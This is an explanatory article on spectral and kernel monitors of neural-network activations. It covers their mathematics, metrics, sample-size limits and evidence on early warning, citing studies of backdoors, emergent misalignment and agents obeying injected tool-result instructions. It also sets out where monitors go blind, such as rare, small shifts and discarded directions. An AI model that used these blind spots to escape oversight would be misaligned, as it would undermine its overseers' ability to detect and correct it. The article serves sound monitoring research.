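# Spectral and kernel monitors of neural network activations: can they give early warning of unusual model states?

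## What is an activation monitor, and what would count as an early warning?

An activation monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal numbers as it runs, reduces them to a score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Other researchers have built monitors that look for backdoors (planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger), for answers that are going wrong, and for training runs that are about to fail.

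A spectral monitor computes a score from how the network's activity spreads over different directions, while a kernel monitor uses the similarities between inputs. Much of their appeal is that both can work without examples of the failure they might need to detect. Whether they can serve as early warnings depends on whether they raise an alarm before the event and how often they raise false alarms.

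### Activations and their spectrum

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, called an activation. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

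Stacking activations as rows gives an activation matrix. Here is a toy one, with four inputs and a layer that produces only two numbers:

| Input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 |

When plotted, the four rows form a small cloud of points around (5, 3), stretched from lower left to upper right. The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape using the variance of each coordinate (the average squared distance from the mean, here 2.5 for both) and the covariance between them, here 1.5. The covariance is positive because inputs with a high first number tend to have a high second number too.

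The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the cloud's principal axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one axis. In the toy example, the variance is 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal. The set of eigenvalues, {4, 1}, is the spectrum, and 80% of the total variance lies along the rising diagonal. A real layer has thousands of eigenvalues, and a spectral monitor can track whether the variance is becoming concentrated in a few directions or spreading over many.

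The monitor can also check whether a new activation is far from the mean in a direction where normal data vary little. Suppose a fifth input gives (7, 1). Both numbers have occurred before, so checking each coordinate separately would find nothing unusual. But the point lies off the cloud's long axis, 2.8 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the spread is small. Input A is at the same Euclidean distance from the mean but only 1.4 standard deviations away. Distance measured in these units is called the Mahalanobis distance, which appears throughout the literature on monitors.

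"Spectral" has a second meaning that can mislead readers searching for this work. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) uses it to refer to Fourier and wavelet frequencies, not eigenvalues.

A kernel matrix contains the similarity between every pair of inputs, while the covariance matrix contains the covariance between every pair of coordinates. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), for instance, compares recent inputs with reference inputs using a similarity that equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

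### What a monitor watches, and what the event is

The simplest monitor judges one input at a time, and the event it should detect is an input that makes the model work abnormally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The event was a prompt with a Bob-like name. For the Gemini monitors, the event is a prompt that seeks help with an attack.

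A monitor can instead judge a batch or stream of inputs. Someone trying to copy a model through its public interface may send thousands of queries that each look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore tests whether a whole window of traffic differs from benign traffic, using numerical representations from a separate text encoder. The event here is a change in the distribution of inputs. It can have an innocent cause, but an operator would still want to know about it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared real user prompts across time, user groups and places. Models fine-tuned on prompts from one setting lost on average 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on prompts from the setting under test.

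An event that happens during generation has a position in the output. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that fall into a repetition loop and never leave it, and marks the first token of the first loop as the onset. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The paper dates a failure to the first moment when the robot handles the wrong object, drops something or stops making progress, or to the timeout if none of these happens in a failed attempt.

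In a training run, the monitor compares checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. The event may be an explosion of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), as in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025). It may also be desirable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), for example, tries to predict when a model will acquire a new ability. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) looked for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. It called a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of the checkpoint's scored answers to test questions were misaligned.

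Researchers must choose when each of these events begins, and that choice affects how early an alarm appears to be. De Negri and colleagues placed the onset before any repetition is visible in the text. If they had placed it at the second cycle of the loop, every alarm would have looked earlier.

### Measuring an alarm

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and 20 of them fall into a loop. A monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 normal answers.

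| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score beyond which the monitor raises an alarm | Alarm at 0.8 or higher |
| Detection rate | Share of real events that the monitor flags | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal cases that the monitor flags | 49 of 980, or 5% of answers |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real events | 16 of 65, or 25% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect | Loops score 0.9 and 0.4, normal answers 0.5 and 0.2: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
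| Lead time | How long before the event the alarm comes | Alarm at token 300, loop at token 450: 150 tokens |

The false-alarm rate needs a unit, because a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of tokens is far more of a nuisance than one that wrongly flags 5% of answers. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) shows that precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the event is.

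Papers report AUROC more often than any other metric, but it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at a particular threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether a monitor could predict if an AI agent would obey malicious instructions it had just read in a tool result. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed 40 such cases, so the evidence is insufficient by that rule, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain why the monitor detected none of the 38.

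A threshold also has to mean the same thing in every case. The loss-explosion study tried the spectral norm, the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any input, as a warning signal. A value of 7.5 was harmless in one experiment, but a value of about 2.5 came before a failure in another, so an engineer watching a single run would not have known where to set the threshold.

### Trusted data or labelled examples

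There are two main ways to build the scorer. An unsupervised monitor learns only from trusted data, meaning examples the developer takes to be normal, and gives high scores to anything that looks different. For example, Johnston and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of activations on easy questions that the model answered in its normal mode, then scored each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

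A probe is a small classifier trained to tell the model's activations on normal texts from those on harmful texts. The developer runs labelled examples of both through the model, records the activations, and trains the probe on them. Running the probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Probes usually detect threats better than unsupervised methods when their training labels match the threat. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six language models, using harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while Mahalanobis distance from the safe data reached 0.76 to 0.91. The gap was wider at a usable threshold with 5% false alarms, where the probe caught 88% to 96% of the unsafe cases and Mahalanobis distance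 caught 26% to 64%. Even the best unsupervised method for each model caught only 36% to 73%.

The gap between unsupervised monitors and classifiers trained on attacks can be smaller. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 9.4% of the time under an unsupervised monitor and 5.6% of the time under the best classifier trained on examples of other attacks.

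Monitors that need no labels are useful because defenders often have none. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Watch the Weights* that classifiers on activations, or probes, need a substantial number of anomalous examples, but in practice anomalies are rare and of unknown kind. They add that clustering mixed, unlabelled data doesn't solve this, since a handful of anomalies will not form a visible cluster. A monitor that learns only from trusted data needs no anomalous examples. Probes are also fragile when the inputs change, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones.

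The developer can also set a threshold using only trusted data, by holding some back and picking the score that only 5% of the held-out data exceed. Trusted data cannot provide the detection rate, because measuring it requires real events, or at least convincing imitations of them.

### Unusual, harmful, under way, or still to come

An activation monitor gives early warning only if it fires before the event. Papers on these monitors tend to conflate the claim that a monitor does this with three others: that the model's state is unusual, that the state is harmful, and that the monitor fires during the event.

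Unsupervised monitors are weakest at distinguishing harmful inputs from merely unusual ones. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that their trusted data had not covered, everyday reasoning questions and requests for help. The AUROC of one of their methods fell from between 0.76 and 0.94 across the six models to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the models it was below 0.5, so harmless inputs typically scored higher than unsafe ones. The AUROC recovered to at least 0.96 after the researchers adjusted the method with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This adjustment needs only a small share of the data, but it uses labels, which partly weakens the claim that the monitor can work against unknown threats.

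De Negri and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on timing. They trained probes to recognise the approach of a repetition loop on two models, Apertus and Mistral, and set each threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm. The probes were almost equally good at classifying whole responses, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus and 0.992 on Mistral. Yet the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. The alarm preceded the loop in 66% of the flagged Apertus failures and 26% of the Mistral ones. Random alarms would have preceded it in about 25% and 17%, because some land early by chance. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits its length limit also reached an AUROC of 0.999 on both models, although by then the loop has filled the rest of the response.

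An alarm can precede the event and still come too late to be useful. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) predicts robot failures from activations and tests whether the warning comes while the robot can still recover. At a low threshold, the monitor warned in time for 88% of failures, with a median lead of 190 steps, but it also raised false alarms 64% of the time. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to 14%, but it also reduced timely warnings to 33% of failures and the median lead to 70 steps.

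Wording can also make it hard to tell early warning from detection. Nghiem and colleagues report that their monitor fired "at or before" the checkpoint where the model became dangerous in 20 of 24 runs. An alarm at that checkpoint is detection, so at most 20 runs had an early warning.

All of these timed results come from monitors that were trained on labelled failures. There are fewer such results for spectral monitors. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* notes that Hennick and Corlouer's earlier spectral early-warning indicators, derived for four kinds of training transition, had no reported lead time or false-alarm rate. The paper also tested its own label-free indicator, which failed at the confirmation stage.

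## How is a spectrum turned into an anomaly score?

A spectral monitor reduces thousands of eigenvalues to one number that it can compare with a threshold. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and a set of tokens or inputs, run the model, and record the activations as rows of a matrix.
2. Subtract the mean activation from every row.
3. Form the covariance matrix.
4. Compute its eigenvalues.
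5. Combine the eigenvalues into a score.
6. Raise an alarm if the score crosses the threshold.

Researchers make different choices at every step, so two monitors can produce different numbers from the same model even if their scores have the same name.

### From activations to eigenvalues

Each layer needs its own baseline because the normal spread of activity changes with depth, so a value that is normal at one layer may be abnormal at another. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) computed spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions, at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy was high at the first layer, dropped sharply, and then rose to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

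Using more layers does not always improve detection. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, looked for backdoors in image classifiers and found that detection was worse when they used other layers along with the last convolutional layer. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, uses every third or fourth layer, because neighbouring layers behave alike, and joins the selected layers' activations into one long row.

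The first token of a text can distort the whole spectrum. In the middle layers of many language models, its activation is hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others, whatever the text is about. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the share of the total that such a token forces into one direction. If the first activation is 100 times as long as each of 500 others, that direction holds at least 95%. With 5,000 others the bound falls to 67%, so the length of the text alone can change the score. When the researchers blocked the step that produces this long activation in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. A monitor can avoid the problem by leaving such tokens out of the matrix.

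Centring, the second step, also has a large effect. The toy matrix in the previous section had eigenvalues 4 and 1, so 80% of the variance lay along the first direction. Without centring, the eigenvalues would be about 37.8 and 1.2, and the first direction's share would be 97%, mostly because the four points lie far from zero. Ettori skips this step, arguing that the normalisation inside language models already keeps activations close to a mean of zero. But that normalisation works on the numbers within one activation and does not bring each coordinate's average over many tokens to zero, as centring does.

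With n rows x₁ to xₙ and mean μ, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and its eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

### Scores that use only the eigenvalues

Suppose a layer produces four numbers per input and their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. The total variance is 8, so the four eigenvector directions account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of it. In the formulas below, pᵢ is direction i's share of the variance, d is the number of dimensions, and the logarithms are natural.

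| Score | Formula | Value for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ₁ | 4 |
| Spectral gap | λ₁ − λ₂, or the ratio λ₁/λ₂ | 2 by either formula |
| Normalised spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by log d | 0.875 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 3.4 |
| Log-determinant | Σ log λᵢ | 2.08 |

In base 2, the four shares contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375 bits to the entropy, for a total of 1.75 bits. Four equal shares would give the maximum of 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 1.75/2, or 0.875. It is 1 when every direction has the same variance and 0 when one direction has all of it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses this normalised form to follow training runs.

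Effective rank converts the same entropy into a number of directions. Here it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the variance is spread as widely as it would be over 3.4 equally strong directions.

The largest eigenvalue and the gap describe only the top of the spectrum. A large gap means one direction stands out from the rest. The log-determinant depends on every eigenvalue, and *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) interprets it as the volume the data occupy.

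Doubling every eigenvalue doubles the largest-eigenvalue score and raises the log-determinant by 2.77, but leaves the entropy, the effective rank and the gap ratio unchanged. A monitor based on entropy will therefore miss a state in which all activity grows by the same factor.

Papers also define effective rank differently. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) computes it from eigenvalues, as above. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) computes it from the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the second definition gives a higher effective rank of 3.8 for the same activations.

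Two related measures give lower counts in the example. The participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², is 2.9, and the stable rank, 1/p₁, is 2. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) shows that all three measures belong to one family. They agree when the variance is spread equally over some directions and is zero in the rest. Otherwise, they differ in how much weight they give the largest eigenvalues.

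A simpler option is to count the strong directions. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) counts the singular values that are at least the largest value divided by a chosen factor. In the example, the singular values are in the proportions 2, 1.41, 1 and 1, so a factor of 1.5 puts the threshold at about 1.33 and gives a count of 2.

### What the rows stand for

A single activation has no spread, so all of these scores need a matrix with several rows. The score describes either one prompt or a whole dataset, depending on where the rows come from. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same entropy formula to the tokens of one prompt to score that prompt, and to a matrix with one average activation per prompt to score the dataset.

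Raimondi and colleagues also use the tokens of one text, so their monitor can judge a single answer. Ettori recomputes the spectrum over a sliding window of the most recent generation steps as the model writes. Truong and colleagues run a fixed set of inputs through the model during training to score its state at that point in training.

The number of rows also limits the score. After centring, n rows have at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. A text of 50 tokens in a 4,096-dimensional layer therefore has at most 49 non-zero eigenvalues, and its normalised entropy cannot exceed 0.47 however varied the text is. Comparing its score with that of a 500-token text would largely measure the difference in length. Truong and colleagues avoid this by requiring more inputs than dimensions. A language-model monitor usually cannot get that many tokens from one answer, so it should compare windows of equal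 size.

### Mahalanobis distance and whitening

Mahalanobis distance can judge a single activation, because the mean and covariance come from trusted data. For a new activation x, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ

where yᵢ is how far x lies from the mean along principal direction i. The second form shows what the inverse matrix does: it divides each squared deviation by the eigenvalue of its direction. With eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, a deviation of 3 along the first direction adds 9/4, or 2.25. The same deviation along the last direction adds 9/1, or 9.

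This division can greatly affect detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. They split its 512 principal directions into the nine with the most variance, which held about 70% of the total, and the other 503. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.881 over the top nine, 0.941 over the other 503, and 0.939 over all 512.

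Those 503 directions were of little use for the model's task. A classifier using only those directions was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one using the top nine. So in this model, the best evidence of an anomaly came from directions in which normal data barely vary, and scores such as the largest eigenvalue give those directions almost no weight.

Whitening applies the same rescaling to the activations themselves. The monitor rotates them onto the principal directions and divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. The trusted data then have a variance of 1 in every direction, and Euclidean distance from the mean equals the Mahalanobis distance. In the example, the deviations of 3 become 1.5 and 3, whose squares are again 2.25 and 9. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out that there are infinitely many whitening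 transformations, because any further rotation keeps the variances at 1. The choice doesn't affect a distance score, since rotations preserve distances.

Whitening is also useful for batches. Suppose the trusted eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and in a new batch the variance along the last direction rises from 1 to 3. The batch's largest eigenvalue is still 4, so a monitor that tracks only that value raises no alarm. Whitening the batch with the trusted covariance gives eigenvalues of 3, 1, 1 and 1, which makes the change obvious. The quantum entropy score that Johnston and colleagues tested starts with this kind of whitening.

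### When there are fewer samples than dimensions

Dividing by eigenvalues fails when some are zero. The covariance matrix of a thousand trusted examples in 4,096 dimensions has at least 3,097 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse and its log-determinant is minus infinity.

Eigenvalues just above zero also make the squared distance unstable. If the monitor estimates a direction's variance as 0.01, a deviation of 3 along it adds 900 to the squared distance. If the estimate is 0.0001, the same deviation adds 90,000. Such small variances are hard to estimate from small samples, so noise can dominate the score. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) describes the same problem in whitening, where near-zero eigenvalues amplify unimportant variation. Entropy is much less sensitive. For the spectrum 4, 2, 1 and 0.01 it is 0.70, and replacing 0.01 with 0.0001 lowers it only to 0.69.

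The usual remedy is regularisation, which raises the smallest eigenvalues before the division. The simplest version adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Adding 1 to those in the example gives 5, 3, 2 and 2, so the two deviations of 3 score 1.8 and 4.5 instead of 2.25 and 9. *COMBOOD* (2026) notes that a very large constant turns Mahalanobis distance into roughly Euclidean distance.

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage instead moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards their average, and a formula sets that fraction from the data. If the fraction were a quarter, eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would become 3.5, 2, 1.25 and 1.25. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses this method because its high-dimensional covariance estimate is unstable. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found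 that shrinkage did especially well with only five or ten examples, where the plain estimate did worse.

Another option is to discard every direction in which the trusted data have no variance, as Johnston and colleagues did for one of their scores. This makes the calculation possible, but an anomaly that moves the activation only along a discarded direction leaves the score unchanged. Shrinkage has a milder version of this drawback because it gives less weight to the low-variance directions, which contributed most to detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test. Developers have to balance sensitivity against noise, and the right amount of regularisation depends on how much trusted data they have.

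Log-determinant scores need the same protection. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) add 0.001 to each eigenvalue in their EigenScore, which compares several answers to one question. A zero eigenvalue then contributes log 0.001, or about −6.9, instead of minus infinity. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements the score, keeps the constant but by default averages activations over the generated tokens at the last available layer, whereas *INSIDE* uses the last token at the middle layer. The EigenScore results in the two papers therefore come from different measurements.

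### From the score to an alarm

The threshold may be an upper or a lower limit. Raimondi and colleagues treat a high count of strong directions as a sign that a text contains false or unsupported claims. Truong and colleagues watch for entropy to fall below about 0.61. In their small models, this drop came before a sudden improvement on new data. A developer needs evidence about whether high or low entropy signals the event they want to detect, because neither is a warning in itself.

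The limit can come from the scores of held-out trusted data or from theory. If normal activations are Gaussian and the covariance is accurate, squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. With four dimensions, only 0.1% of normal cases exceed 18.5. At that limit, a deviation of 5 along the last direction of the example scores 25 and raises an alarm, while the same deviation along the first direction scores 6.25 and does not.

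Pasini and colleagues set their threshold this way, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Their reference data were 15 simulated harmless updates to a model, and on one dataset each update had 43 measurements, which is far from the conditions the theory assumes. They report that false alarms were still rare, but a developer who relies on the nominal 0.1% false-alarm rate should check it on held-out normal cases.

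A third way is to use examples of the failure. Raimondi and colleagues choose the layer, the counting factor and the threshold on validation data. Ettori computes 22 spectral measurements at each step, including the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution that pure noise would produce, and feeds them to a small recurrent network trained on labelled normal and abnormal sequences. Because the complete monitor needs labels, even though the spectral measurements don't, its results are comparable with those of a probe. They provide little evidence about how well a monitor built from trusted data alone would work.

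### What the calculation costs

Finding every eigenvalue of a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 69 billion for a 4,096-dimensional layer. A monitor that scores one text of T tokens can instead use the T × T matrix of products between activations, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues apart from a constant factor. Raimondi and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of dT² + T³ operations. For 500 tokens, that is about 1.1 billion, roughly 60 times fewer.

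Many scores need only the largest eigenvalues. A truncated decomposition computes just these, which makes Ettori fast enough to monitor a model as it generates text. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. The vector's component along the top eigenvector grows fastest. If the top two eigenvalues are 4 and 2, each multiplication halves the second component relative to the first, so ten multiplications reduce it about a thousandfold. The method is slow when the top two eigenvalues are close together.

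The shortcuts do not work for every score. The log-determinant depends on the smallest eigenvalues as much as the largest, so it cannot be computed from a truncated decomposition. Mahalanobis distance requires the full covariance matrix, but the developer inverts it only once. Scoring a new activation then takes about 17 million multiplications in a 4,096-dimensional layer, around 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. Truong and colleagues report that computing the entropy during training adds less than 1% to the time of each step on standard set-ups.

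### Other things called a spectrum

Papers on activation monitors use "spectrum" in three senses, and only the first involves the scores above.

| Sense | What it records |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | Variance of the activations along each principal direction |
| Fourier frequencies | How quickly activation values rise and fall along an ordered sequence |
| Histogram | How many activation values fall into each size range |

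*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* defines "spectral drift" as the difference in frequency content between one layer and the next. Drift averaged 6.99 for an image classifier's wrong answers and 6.86 for its right ones, a gap much smaller than the spread within either group.

Pasini and colleagues scale a layer's values to lie between −1 and 1, sort them into histograms, and compare the histograms from before and after an update. Randomly shuffling each activation's coordinates would destroy the correlations that determine the eigenvalues but leave the histograms unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance they use measures how unusual the changes in the histograms are, so it does not use the covariance of the activations.

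The spectrum of a weight matrix describes the model's parameters. It is fixed before the model processes a prompt, so it cannot show that the prompt is unusual. The spectral norm in the loss-explosion study is a weight-matrix measure. Truong and colleagues warn that "spectral entropy" also has a weight-matrix version, and that a network can reorganise its activations without a proportional change in the spectra of its weights.

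## How much data does it take to tell a real signal from noise?

A monitor has to estimate the spectrum from a finite number of activations. When a layer has thousands of dimensions, that estimate can be far from the true spectrum, and even a normal batch will have some large eigenvalues due to noise. An anomaly shows up in the top eigenvalue only if it produces an eigenvalue larger than these. Random matrix theory provides formulas for how large the noise eigenvalues get and how strong an anomaly must be to stand out.

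### Why pure noise has large eigenvalues

Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions and its activations are pure noise, with independent coordinates of variance 1. Then all 4,096 eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal 1.

Each activation has a squared length of about 4,096. If we estimate that matrix from n = 512 inputs, each input therefore adds about 4,096/512 = 8 to the estimated variance along its own direction, where the true variance is only 1. The estimate has at most 512 non-zero eigenvalues, which sum to the total variance of about 4,096, so they average about 8.

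The spread of the eigenvalues depends on the ratio γ = d/n. Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that when d and n are both large, the non-zero noise eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². With 512 inputs, γ is 8 and they run from 3.3 to 14.7. With 40,960 inputs, γ is 0.1 and they run from 0.47 to 1.73.

The largest noise eigenvalue varies little from batch to batch. *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives its distribution, the Tracy–Widom law. By the paper's formula, this eigenvalue would exceed 14.72 in only 5% of noise batches of 512 inputs. For batches of 40,960 inputs, the corresponding value is 1.734. If activations were noise of this kind, a developer could set the threshold from theory alone.

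The same distortion affects other spectral scores. For 512 noise inputs, the normalised spectral entropy is about 0.74 when the true value is 1, and the effective rank is about 480 when the true value is 4,096.

### The detectability threshold

Now suppose one direction has true variance 1 + θ, while every other direction still has variance 1. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the top eigenvalue separates from the noise only if θ exceeds √γ. Below that point, its limiting distribution is the same as it would be without the extra variance.

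| Inputs (d = 4,096) | γ | Noise eigenvalues reach | θ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 14.7 | 2.83 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.10 |

Their proof covers Gaussian data made of complex numbers, and they conjectured the same critical value for real numbers. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that the threshold holds for real data too, Gaussian or not, provided the average fourth power of the noise is finite. Above the threshold, the top eigenvalue settles at

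(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

which is always larger than the true variance. The formula is accurate at realistic sizes. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, two directions had true variances of 4 and 3, for which the formula predicts eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75. Baik and Silverstein observed 4.59 and 3.78 with Gaussian data, and 4.67 and 3.76 with data that took only the values −1 and 1.

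The eigenvector is also unreliable near the threshold. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula, which it credits to Johnstone and Lu, for the squared cosine of the angle between the top sample eigenvector and the true direction. It equals (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) above the threshold and zero below it. With 512 inputs and θ = 4, a true variance of 5 appears as an eigenvalue of 15, just above the noise, and the eigenvector is about 66 degrees off. An operator who used this eigenvector to find the inputs responsible for an alarm could easily pick the wrong ones. With 40,960 inputs and θ = 1, the error is about 25 degrees.

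A monitor might instead look for a direction that has lost variance. Baik and Silverstein show that such a direction produces a separate small eigenvalue only if its variance falls below 1 − √γ, which is 0.68 with 40,960 inputs. When there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalues do not reveal the loss, even if the direction's variance has fallen to zero.

### One anomalous input in a hundred

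Suppose 1% of inputs are anomalous, and each is shifted by 5 noise standard deviations in the same direction. A share ε of inputs shifted by s adds ε(1 − ε)s² to the variance along that direction, which here is 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25. The shift can't be detected from the top eigenvalue until √(d/n) falls below about 0.25, where d is the number of activation dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With d = 4,096, that takes about 67,000 inputs, about 670 of them anomalous.

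| Share of inputs that are anomalous | Shift, in standard deviations | Extra variance | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.25 | 810 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.25 | 67,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.025 | 6.6 million |

When anomalies are rare, halving their share of the inputs roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed to detect them, while halving the shift they cause in the activations multiplies that number by 16. A spectral monitor that uses the top eigenvalue therefore detects large or common changes much better than rare, subtle ones.

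An anomaly that passes the threshold can still be hard to detect. With 100,000 inputs, the anomaly in the third row produces an eigenvalue of about 1.454, while the noise reaches 1.446. If the developer's estimate of the noise variance were 1% too low, the noise would reach about 1.460 on the monitor's scale and cause false alarms.

More measurements can also make detection harder. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009) point out in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise* that adding sensors raises the threshold. Joining the activations of several layers into one long row has the same effect. With eight layers and independent noise in each, the threshold rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. An anomaly that appears in only one layer therefore becomes harder to detect, while one that appears equally in all eight becomes easier to detect because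 θ grows eightfold.

The threshold also applies to monitors that track changes in a model's weights during training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, argues that it is irrelevant there because the smallest singular value was 9 to 300 times the critical signal strength in windows of about ten updates to a model with about 160 million parameters. But the observed singular values include noise as well as signal. By Xu's formulas, a window of pure noise would have singular values about 65 times the critical strength, so these ratios are not evidence that every direction contains a signal.

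### What a monitor can still detect below the threshold

The threshold limits which anomalies a developer can detect from the top eigenvalue when their direction is unknown. A developer who knows the direction, perhaps from a probe, can measure the variance along it and ignore the other 4,095 dimensions. With 512 normal inputs, the estimate of that variance has a standard error of about 0.06, so an increase of 0.25 is about four standard errors. Detecting the same anomaly from the top eigenvalue takes about 130 times as many inputs.

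If the direction is known, a monitor can also check inputs one at a time. A threshold of 3 standard deviations along that direction would catch about 98% of the anomalous inputs and flag about 0.1% of the normal ones.

A monitor can also score single inputs without a known direction, but this anomaly would be hard to detect that way. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and the shift adds only 25. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, the monitor would catch about 9% of anomalous ones, even with a perfect estimate of the mean and covariance. A shift of 30 standard deviations would add 900 and be easy to detect.

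Some information also remains in the other eigenvalues. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) studies Gaussian data with one unknown direction of extra variance. Below the threshold, tests based on the largest eigenvalue detect the signal no more often than they raise false alarms, but tests that use all the eigenvalues do slightly better. The paper calls earlier researchers' description of the threshold as a fundamental limit on detection overly pessimistic.

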